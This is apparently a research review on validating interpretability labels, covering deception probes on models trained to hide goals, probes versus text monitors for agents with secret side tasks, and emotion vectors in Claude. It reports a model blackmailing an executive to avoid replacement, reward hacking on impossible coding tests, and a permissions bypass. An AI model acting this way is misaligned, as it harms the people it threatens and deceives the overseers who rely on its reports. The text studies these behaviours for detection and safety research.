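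One exception was a model trained to do badly at mathematics, on which the probe had an AUROC of only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model did not believe it had the goal when it denied having it, and they report an AUROC of 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They cite other evidence too, but if researchers attribute every miss to a missing belief, no result can count against the probe.

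In another case, they trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false positive rate. With free-tier users, where the model behaved normally, the probe flagged 2% of the same denials. The model may have represented those denials as true in that context. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have seen low scores and missed its goal of steering business customers.

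### Unusually readable models

Training a model on one narrow subject can also leave traces that a real hidden goal might not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms. They ran each one and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the training, but the differences still revealed its subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the differences decoded to words such as "culinary".

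The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each organism had learned. It identified the broad aim for 91% of the organisms after at most five exchanges with the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data removed most of the traces, although some models then learned the intended facts less well.

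The result is a clear warning for tests in which an auditor has to discover what a model's training was about. It applies less directly to lie detectors, because a trace present in all of a model's activations can't by itself separate that model's lies from its honest answers. The trace could matter more when researchers compare two models that make the same denial, one falsely and one truthfully. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this in one test and got an AUROC of 0.995. Their probe had not learned from examples of organisms lying, so the trace is less likely to explain their result. They could check by repeating the comparison on organisms trained with plenty of unrelated text.

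Cooney and colleagues' results show that model organisms are hard for some detectors. But if a detector works only on narrowly trained model organisms, researchers shouldn't assume it will be equally sensitive to a goal that emerges during ordinary training.

### Comparison with a reader and a plain probe

A deception probe may perform well and still add nothing to what someone could learn by reading the transcript. Researchers should therefore compare it with a text-only monitor and with the simplest available probe, on the same cases and at the same false positive rate.

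Hollinsworth and colleagues made both. They used two sets of simulated computer tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which some agents had secret orders to do something the user hadn't asked for. Their text monitor was a language model that read each agent's actions, but not its reasoning or system prompt, and gave them a suspicion score.

| Test | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
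| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

These differences are small, but AUROC is again an incomplete measure. At a 1% false positive rate on the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the text monitor. The researchers set every detector's threshold on the test data, so the absolute rates are probably optimistic. Probes also take far less compute to run than a second large model.

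The design addresses one problem that has troubled the invented team. The harmless steps in the test included those an agent took after it was ordered to do its secret task but before it started. A probe that detected only the order would have flagged these steps too.

A text monitor's performance depends on the text available to it. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro to judge prompted lies, giving it access to the chain of thought. For the reasoning model GLM-5.1, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the probe on the answer itself. For Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that writes no chain of thought, the judge scored 0.53 and the probe 0.84, presumably because the judge could identify a wrong trivia answer but could not distinguish a lie from a mistake. The judge scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but this is partly an artefact of the researchers selecting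 lies that were visible in the reasoning.

Probes should have the clearest advantage when the transcript alone can't show whether a label applies. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, models from Chinese developers answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes repeating official falsehoods. All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. However, the test was made easier by leaving out answers that the judge rated only partly false. The judge, a model from another country, could also identify the falsehoods from the text, so the probes' advantage is only over a text monitor with the same blind spots as the model it monitors.

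The denials of hidden goals are a better example, since the same words can be true from one model and false from another. The researchers compared the probe with a "self-report" method that needs no access to activations. They asked each organism whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for self-report and 0.908 for the probe. The probe detected a real internal signal, but on a typical organism it performed no better than the model's own output probabilities.

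Comparing a complicated detector with a plain probe shows whether the added complexity is justified. Hollinsworth and colleagues' most elaborate probe is a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens at once. On most of the larger models, its AUROC in SHADE-Arena was within 0.05 of the AUROC for an average of ordinary linear probes. On Kimi K3, a large open model, it scored 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the averaged linear probes. The benefit of the more complex probe therefore varies by model, and reporting results from only some models could exaggerate or miss it.

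*AgentDecept* does not test a text monitor or compare types of probe in its main experiments. The lack of a text monitor matters particularly because a language model created the reference answers by reading the transcripts and tool records. A text monitor given the same information might match or outperform the probe.

For the furniture shop, the first comparison could be even simpler, using a short program that checks every delivery date the agent promises against the order system. This would raise hardly any false alarms. The team needs its signature only for lies that the program can't catch, such as a false reason for recommending one sofa over another. It has no confirmed examples of those lies, so it can't yet say how many the signature would miss.

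## Predictions that could prove a label wrong

Even without confirmed examples of unprompted lies, the team can test its label. It can write down what the name implies about cases it has not looked at, then check those predictions.

### What makes a prediction risky

A prediction is risky if the researcher fixes it before the test, at least one rival explanation predicts a different result, and the researcher has said which result would count against the label.

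Suppose the team predicts that its signature will score higher on the deceptive transcripts in another batch of the same kind. This prediction could come true even if the label were wrong. The new deceptive answers would also follow an order to mislead, and they would be about insider trading more often than the honest ones, so a direction that tracked either the order or finance would also score higher on them.

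The value of a result depends on how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another. If a safe prediction has a 99% chance of success under the label "deception" and a 98% chance under "finance", success multiplies the odds in favour of "deception" by only about 1.01. A prediction with an 80% chance under "deception" and a 10% chance under "finance" multiplies them by 8 if it succeeds. Starting from even odds, success of this second prediction would raise the probability of "deception" to 89%, and failure would lower it to 18%.

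The game with allies and rivals is a real example, because the labels "truth" and "prescribed answer" lead to opposite predictions for rivals. Jayabahu also expected the probes' scores to correlate with how often each model deceived or how confident its answers were, but reports that neither hypothesis held.

### Three risky predictions for the deception signature

| Prediction | Rival that predicts otherwise | Result that would count against "deception" |
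|---|---|---|
| The direction computed from English transcripts also separates lies from honest answers in Russian | English words such as "mislead" | An AUROC near 0.5 in Russian |
| Lies score higher than sincere errors | Wrong answers of any kind | Similar scores for both |
| Without the direction, the sales agent gives the true delivery date | Information about the date | A vague or random date |

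If a signature is correctly labeled "deception", it should also appear when the model lies in a new language. Nyoma (2026) reports in *Rift* that a probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, with answer length controlled. A probe that reacted only to English vocabulary would have failed this test. If the team's signature failed in Russian, and the model could lie competently in Russian, the team would have to narrow the name to "deception in English". The narrower name might still be enough for a shop whose customers all speak English.

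**Sincere error.** The team could tell the model to lie about geography and be honest about history, then compare its lies with its honest mistakes. Both would be false answers given under the same system prompt. Swapping the subjects in half of the transcripts would control for topic.

The team also has to know which mistakes are sincere. To find out what a model believes, von Klinski and colleagues asked the default assistant each question five times and discarded the questions it got wrong. The team could instead keep the questions that the model gets wrong in the same way every time. The team could also check the model's written reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did.

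If lies and errors scored the same, the signature might still help flag unreliable answers, but a high score would not be evidence that the model meant to mislead. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It repeats the designs of earlier deception experiments and adds interventions to test whether misleading the recipient contributed to the model's preference for an answer, and whether the goal came from the model or the prompt.

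If ablating the direction changed nothing, the team would have no evidence that the model uses it. Garbled text would mean the edit was too crude to test the label. This happened when Nyoma's direction was added to honest runs, which produced incoherent text and no coherent lies in eight attempts. Subtracting the direction never turned a lie into the truth in another eight. These are small samples, because a method that worked 30% of the time would still fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

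A removal test can show which of two names fits a direction better. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied models that write one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. They subtracted a "sign direction" at the point where the model writes the sign. If the direction represented mistakes, subtracting it should have repaired wrong signs and left correct ones alone. In Llama 3.3 70B, on one type of problem, it flipped 42 of 121 minus signs in faulty solutions, but also 131 of 138 correct minus signs. It flipped none of 72 correct plus signs. "Minus" is therefore a much better name than "mistake", though not a perfect one, because the edit also flipped 29 of 68 plus signs in faulty solutions.

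### The case against intuition

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) use two case studies to argue that interpretability researchers rely too heavily on intuition and too rarely state hypotheses that could be proved wrong.

Some saliency maps look much the same for trained and random networks. Leavitt and Morcos add a test of usefulness. If a map explains a network's decision, people who see it should be better at predicting what the network will do. In a 2017 experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, maps did not improve people's predictions about a network that answered questions about images. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues found only a weak improvement.

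The other case study is research on single neurons. Radford and colleagues found a "sentiment neuron" in a language network in 2017, but when Donnelly and Roegiest ablated it two years later, the network detected sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos trained image networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of image. The networks still worked without such neurons, and some performed better. However, Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating selective neurons in language networks did more damage than ablating others.

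Leavitt and Morcos then improve a hypothesis in four steps. The table gives a shortened version of their example and an equivalent for the deception signature.

| Strength | Selective neurons | Deception signature |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | They are the foundation of how networks function | It is central to the model's dishonesty |
| Weak | Networks contain them | Some direction separates lies from honest answers |
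| Average | Ablating them lowers accuracy | Ablating it makes the model lie less |
| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for curves hurts accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If networks rely more on directions spread across neurons, ablating those hurts more | Ablating it restores the true date, and the model still obeys an order to answer in French. If the direction carries obedience, the model ignores that order too |

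The very weak hypothesis can't be falsified because nobody has defined "foundation". The weak one can be, but a researcher who searches enough neurons or directions is almost certain to confirm it, so falsifiability alone is a low standard. Only the strong version includes a rival hypothesis and a result that would favour the rival. Leavitt and Morcos still consider intuition essential for finding hypotheses.

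### Grades for four families of methods

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They say falsifiable claims help developers debug a known failure, reproducible ones help them detect a faulty mechanism behind an acceptable answer, and predictive ones help them anticipate failures that no test has yet revealed.

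In Lee and colleagues' main example, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as masculine, and one neuron seems responsible. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man a doctor, the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well. Both labels can be reproducible, so they say that only predictions about different data can decide between them. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a male teacher would distinguish the two.

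They grade four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts chosen by experts, such as features of a knee X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. Attention here means maps showing which tokens a model draws on when it processes another token.

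No method passes all three standards, but Lee and colleagues barely argue for the individual grades. The table appears in their conclusion without criteria for "yes", "maybe" or "no". The best-supported grade is the "no" for the reproducibility of SAEs, where they cite evidence that features depend on the SAE's training data, including a refusal feature from chat data that did not carry over to web text. They also support two of the grades for concept bottlenecks by noting that experts can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves, and that the concepts transfer poorly between tasks. For attention, they mostly repeat Leavitt and Morcos's complaint that heatmaps are descriptive.

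The "yes" for the reproducibility of probing comes with almost no supporting argument and is hard to accept. In Noël's and Jayabahu's experiments, rewording the prompts alone reversed a result.

The paper defines falsifiability as a property of a claim, so grading whole methods on it is also odd. A researcher can use the same SAE feature to make an unfalsifiable claim or one that a single experiment could refute.

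### Do interpretability tools improve predictions?

If a tool reveals why a model did something, its user should be better at predicting when the model would do otherwise. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this in a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their system, CHIVE, creates the test questions in four steps:

1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
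2. An investigator model flags an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question for recognising it in a response. The question then stays fixed.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways. For each edit, the target model gives 30 new responses, and another model counts how many show the behaviour.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep the best-supported cases.

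In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one response.

Each test question is a claim that a particular edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and exclude cases in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

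A predictor, which is another language model, reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It then does the same with up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The difference in AUROC measures what the tool adds. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
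| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's score clearly worse. The researchers also found no benefit when they used a second target model or varied the number of tool calls and tokens.

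The predictors did use the tools. With the natural language autoencoder (NLA), Opus was more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma had copied the name of a video streamer from an unrelated default setting. The NLA's text mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the setting would make no difference.

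The experiment covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict. Most of the behaviours were simpler than the concealment or test awareness that developers look for in audits. Since the scores are averages over many claims, a single well-tested label could still be useful.

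Karvonen and colleagues also question whether NLAs are needed to generate hypotheses. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that earlier researchers had explained with NLAs, including the switch from English into Russian, and asked the models to guess the causes. For every behaviour, each model's first three guesses included the published cause in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but they are a reason to compare an NLA's hypotheses with those of a model that has read only a description of the behaviour.

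In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to the company's own release reports. The statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without that view. That is a prediction, though the report doesn't present it as one. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive evidence only, and separating what the transcript shows from what only the tool shows.

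### Preregistration and validity gates

To preregister a study, researchers record their hypotheses, analysis and pass marks before they see the data. This limits researcher degrees of freedom, a term Leavitt and Morcos borrow from psychology for choices such as which observations to exclude. The invented team had many such choices because it could pick from 180 candidate signatures.

Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose layers, a direction and pass marks for five models. They then froze their predictions and tested them on 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed. They predicted that steering would fail in Phi-4, although its sign decision was as sharply located in the late layers as any other model's. Someone who thought that finding the right layers was enough to control a behaviour would have predicted that steering would work. Steering changed only about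 4% of the minus signs in Phi-4's faulty solutions, compared with up to 93% in other models.

A preregistration can also set a minimum effect size. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) did this before collecting data on six Gemma 2 models, so that a tiny but statistically significant difference would not count as a success. Hollowell predicted that the main dimension of the models' emotion directions would explain more of the variation in larger models, but its share fell from 31.6% in the smallest base model to 26.7% in the largest. Hollowell labels each analysis by when it was planned and discloses that some scoring details were settled only after the data had been collected. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) also reports a result opposite to its preregistered prediction.

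Some studies add validity gates, which are conditions that an experiment must meet before its result counts. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes an early stage that ended before its causal experiment because a strict behavioural screen failed. There is little point in looking for the mechanism behind a task that the model can't do. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, first checked whether the run had gone as planned and only then whether the hypothesis had passed, because a broken run can produce numbers that look like a negative result. It also fixed in advance which sentences its authors could write for each outcome.

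Gates also make it easier to report experiments that did not succeed. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) lists two planned experiments that never started and a third that ran in full but did not pass its gate. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), all three gates in the first stage failed, and the researchers followed the plans they had written for that outcome without lowering any threshold.

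The cut-offs for passing a test may be arbitrary. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) sets out eleven gates for safety probes but describes its cut-offs as operational choices, and says that a pass supports a claim only under the tested conditions. A prediction that would probably succeed even if the label were wrong is still a weak test when preregistered. Readers also need a way to check when the prediction was recorded. A record in the researchers' own code repository is weaker evidence of the date than one in a public registry, because a repository's owner can rewrite its history.

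### Blaming something other than the label

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. The team's prediction about Russian follows from its label only if the model can lie in Russian, the team chose the right layer and token, and the transcripts are correctly labelled. If the prediction fails, the label or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which, so someone could always keep the label "deception" by blaming the choice of layer.

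A researcher who explains a negative result after seeing it may be right, but the explanation is a new hypothesis and needs new data. Agarwal and colleagues attribute some near-misses in Gemma to the sites they had fixed for scoring, and note that a failed prediction for Qwen came out right one layer later. Karvonen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for their negative result, including that activations lack the causal information, that current tools fail to bring it out, or that the predictors needed better instructions.

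Fixing the dataset, layer and threshold in advance stops researchers from choosing an excuse to suit the result, though it doesn't solve Duhem's logical problem. Checking the other assumptions separately also makes a failed test more informative. In the earlier calculation, a correct label had a 20% chance of failing its test because something else might go wrong, so the "deception" label still had an 18% probability of being correct after a failure. If validity gates cut that 20% to 1%, the probability after a failure would fall to about 1%.

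The cost is that the team may fix a bad choice and reject a good label. It can reduce this risk by using pilot data to choose the layer, as Agarwal and colleagues did, and then testing on fresh transcripts. For the Russian test, the team could write down these rules:

- **Setup.** Use the layer, token and direction already chosen on English transcripts.
- **Gate.** The model must give the false answer in at least 80 of 100 Russian conversations that call for a lie, and the signature must still reach an AUROC of 0.9 on new English ones. Otherwise the test gives no verdict.
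- **Verdict.** An AUROC of at least 0.8 in Russian counts as a pass. Below 0.65, the team drops the claim that the signature detects deception across languages. Anything in between is inconclusive.

If the signature then scored 0.55 in Russian, the team might still suspect that another layer would have worked. It could test that layer on new Russian transcripts but would have to report the first result as a failure.

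## Two cases: emotion vectors and the global workspace

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two sets of labels that have faced more of these tests than most. One set names emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other names words that a model is ready to say but hasn't said, which the researchers collectively call a "global workspace".

### Building the emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 has a direction for each of 171 emotions and that these directions influence its behaviour. They call this "functional emotions" and stress that it doesn't imply the model feels anything. They say the "desperate" vector carries the concept of desperation, which the model may apply to itself, a user or a character in a story.

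They built the vectors in four steps:

1. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, which makes 1,200 stories per emotion. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
2. For each story, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged these results over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions.
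4. They ran the model on neutral dialogues and found the main directions along which its activations varied there. They then removed from every emotion vector whatever lay along those directions, using enough of them to cover half of the variation.

The method resembles the invented team's difference of averages but avoids one of that team's mistakes. Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the "desperate" vector can't simply be a direction for eviction notices. But the last step removes only what varies in neutral dialogues, so anything that accompanies desperation in stories and is rare in those dialogues, such as urgency, can stay in the vector.

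### Whether the emotion names fit

Sofroniew and colleagues first ran the vectors over a large collection of documents and found that the top passages for each vector matched its name. They also checked which words each vector makes the model more likely to say. For "desperate" these included "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and for "sad" they included "grief" and "tears".

The researchers then wrote twelve prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it. In the one for "desperate", the user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. The matching vectors responded strongly, but the "loving" vector responded to all twelve prompts, including one about a burglar at the door. They think Claude was preparing a caring reply. That is plausible, because they took the measurement just before the reply began, but it means a high "loving" score is weak evidence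 about the situation the user describes.

Banning an emotion word doesn't remove the vocabulary that goes with it. A story about a desperate man may never use the word "desperate" but still mention arrest, a lost job and a wife who left. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well such vocabulary alone identifies a story's emotion. The test used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, so word order made no difference and no language model processed the story.

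The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same prompt and a small Qwen model. On new topics, the word averages distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. Directions made from the emotion words alone had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80.

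If word averages can do this, reading emotions from Claude's activations in such stories is weak evidence that Claude represents emotion concepts. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that Claude lacks these concepts, and suggests that steering and edits to a single number are better evidence because word averages can't reproduce those experiments.

In one of those edits, a user reports taking Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the two prompts. In later layers, the "terrified" vector responded more to the higher dose, most of all just before Claude's reply. Vocabulary can't explain this difference because the prompts are otherwise worded identically.

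However, the edit doesn't separate fear from danger. The user is cheerful, and Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the response as the model's assessment of the situation, so the label "danger" would fit as well as "terrified". The researchers could test which fits better by comparing the response to someone terrified of a harmless spider with the response to someone calmly taking an overdose.

### Steering preferences

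The next experiment tested whether the vectors affect what Claude says it would rather do. The researchers wrote 64 activities, asked Claude to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

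They then measured how strongly each activity activated each emotion vector. The correlation between activation and Elo score was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

To test for a causal effect, they split the activities into two equal groups. While the model read the activities in one group, they added a vector at strength 0.5 (half the average length of an activation at that layer). Adding "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against unsteered activities would win about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

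Sofroniew and colleagues repeated this with 35 vectors. How well a vector's activation had predicted preferences correlated with how much steering with it changed them (*r* = 0.85). This partly makes up for the lack of a random-direction control, because steering that only disrupted the model would not raise and lower preferences in the predicted order. But the experiment mostly supports a distinction between pleasant and unpleasant, since the "blissful" vector would have passed equally well if it had been labeled "pleasant".

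### Blackmail and reward hacking

The experiments on misbehaviour test the individual names more closely. In one scenario, Claude plays a company's email assistant and learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised such scenarios as tests so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

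In another experiment, Claude had to write code for tests that were impossible to pass legitimately. One task was to add up a list of 100,000 numbers faster than Python can. An honest programmer would report that the test is too strict. But the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so Claude could pass by checking a few entries and applying a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists. This is reward hacking, getting a good score without doing the intended task.

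The table gives the rates for the blackmail scenario and the summing task at a steering strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. The same change in steering for "calm" reduced reward hacking from about 65% to about 10%.

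Steering may affect Claude's behaviour by making it write frantic text, which it then continues in the same spirit. The blackmail transcripts fit this explanation, because the steered model wrote lines such as "It's my only chance to survive." In the summing task, however, Claude cheated more often when steered towards "desperate", but the example transcript showed no emotion. Steering away from "calm" did produce visibly emotional text, including "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

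Steering with other emotions ruled out some simpler labels. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect of "desperate" isn't due to negative emotion in general. "Calm" made Claude more sycophantic (too ready to agree with users), so it isn't just a direction for good behaviour.

The results for anger show why it matters how researchers count an outcome. Blackmail peaked at a low dose of the "angry" vector and then declined. At a high dose, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. The grader didn't count this as blackmail, so the measured rate fell even though the model's behaviour was still harmful.

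### What "desperate" leaves open

The main text doesn't report steering with random directions of equal length or tests of steered models on unrelated tasks. Random directions probably wouldn't produce this pattern, because general damage to the model wouldn't be expected to raise blackmail to 72% with one sign and lower it to 0% with the other. They would still help show how much of the increase is specific to the vector, as they did in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment.

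A direction for urgency would be a more informative control than a random direction. The "desperate" vector makes the word "urgent" more likely, and in one version of the blackmail scenario the assistant has only seven minutes left to act. If the urgency direction increased blackmail and cheating as much as the "desperate" vector does, "time pressure" would be an equally good name for that vector.

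Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the text at hand, whoever it belongs to, so it would also be a mistake to read a high "desperate" score as evidence that Claude itself is desperate. In the blackmail transcript, one of the sharpest rises in the "desperate" score came as the model read the executive's email begging a colleague to keep the affair private.

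They looked for a direction that tracks a character's lasting emotional state, even when the character hides it. A classifier trained on several kinds of dialogue picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion, so they decided against interpreting the direction as a lasting emotional state. A researcher who relied only on held-out accuracy could easily have labeled it "hidden emotion".

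Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using the vectors to monitor models in real time, with extra checks when the "desperate" or "angry" score is high. The main text gives no sensitivity or false positive rate for such a monitor, and a distressed user or a sad novel might also set it off. The paper did test six versions of the blackmail prompt, with 50 runs each, and "desperate" scores were higher for the versions that produced more blackmail.

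### Emotion vectors in open models

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. Sonnet 4.5 again wrote 205,200 stories because the originals were unavailable.

The main result to replicate was that the vectors are arranged like human emotions. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). In Claude, the main axis of variation among the vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the next axis correlated with arousal at 0.66. In Gemma, the figures were 0.72 and 0.67. Hollowell counts only valence as replicated, because arousal had its own axis only in later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions.

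*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports an arrangement by valence and arousal in three other open models. This arrangement is only modest evidence for the labels, because Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple word-embedding model might show it too. Hollowell's baseline partly confirms this. Gemma's token embeddings already had a correlation of 0.48 with valence but only 0.18 with arousal, so the layers seem to add most of the information about arousal.

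Hollowell's other checks give less support to the individual names. On ordinary text, 90 of the 171 vectors responded most strongly to a digit, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Random directions did this even more often, so the problem comes partly from looking at extreme values. The top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised" included a patent for a combustion engine. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 passages, and Hollowell compares the whole fear family to "a single racing-heart detector". The vectors did tend to respond to emotional passages as a whole, even when the strongest token was irrelevant.

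Results were worse on the twelve prompts that don't name an emotion, where the matching vector never had the highest score in Gemma. After Hollowell corrected for each vector's typical score, it was in the top 15 for all twelve. Hollowell doesn't count this as a success, because the correction came after the strict test had failed. Gemma also had no assistant reply to prepare, so the scores came from the end of the user's message, where the vectors had been less informative in Claude too.

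Hollowell ran no steering experiments, so the replication is not evidence for or against the claims about blackmail and reward hacking. In the table below, "not reported" means the main text of the original paper gives no such result.

| Test of the emotion vectors | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with both signs and several strengths | Preferences, blackmail and reward hacking changed | Passed |
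| Steering with other emotions | "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail | Passed |
| Prompts that don't name the emotion | Matching vectors responded in Claude, but so did "loving" every time | Partly passed |
| Comparison with word averages | These sort similar stories well but can't explain the dose edits | Partly passed |
| Minimal pairs | The dose changed "terrified", but "danger" fits too | Partly passed |
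| Replication on Gemma | Valence replicated, arousal only under some conditions | Partly passed |
| Random directions and unrelated tasks | None | Not reported |
| "Urgency" as a rival to "desperate" | None | Not reported |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | None | Not reported |

### How the Jacobian lens names an activation

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a tool that describes an activation with a list of single words. The tool improves on an older method called the logit lens. At its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing.

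The Jacobian lens first estimates what those layers would do:

1. Calculate how a tiny change to an activation in the chosen layer would change the final-layer activations, both at the same token and at later ones. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix *J* for the layer.
3. Multiply the activation *h* by *J* and apply the model's usual output step:

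lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

Here *W* is the matrix that scores tokens, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are the label.

Suppose activations have two entries, *W* takes the first entry as the score for "France", and the layers in between swap the two entries. For the activation (0, 3), the logit lens gives "France" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens swaps the entries first, so it gives "France" a score of 3 (ignoring the rescaling).

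A word from the lens therefore means, fairly precisely, that the activation makes the model more likely, on average across many contexts, to say that word now or later. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues often claim more than this. They treat "panic" as an emotional reaction, and "fake" and "fictional" as signs that the model recognises a test. These interpretations need separate evidence. The lens also can't label a concept that takes more than one token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

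The most ambitious label applies to the whole set of word directions. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that a few of these directions can combine to form the "J-space", and compare it to the global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain has many separate, specialised processes, and that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared space that all of them can use. The comparison concerns only how information is shared, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

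### Swapping and removing unspoken words

To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers measure an activation's components along two word directions and swap the two values, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

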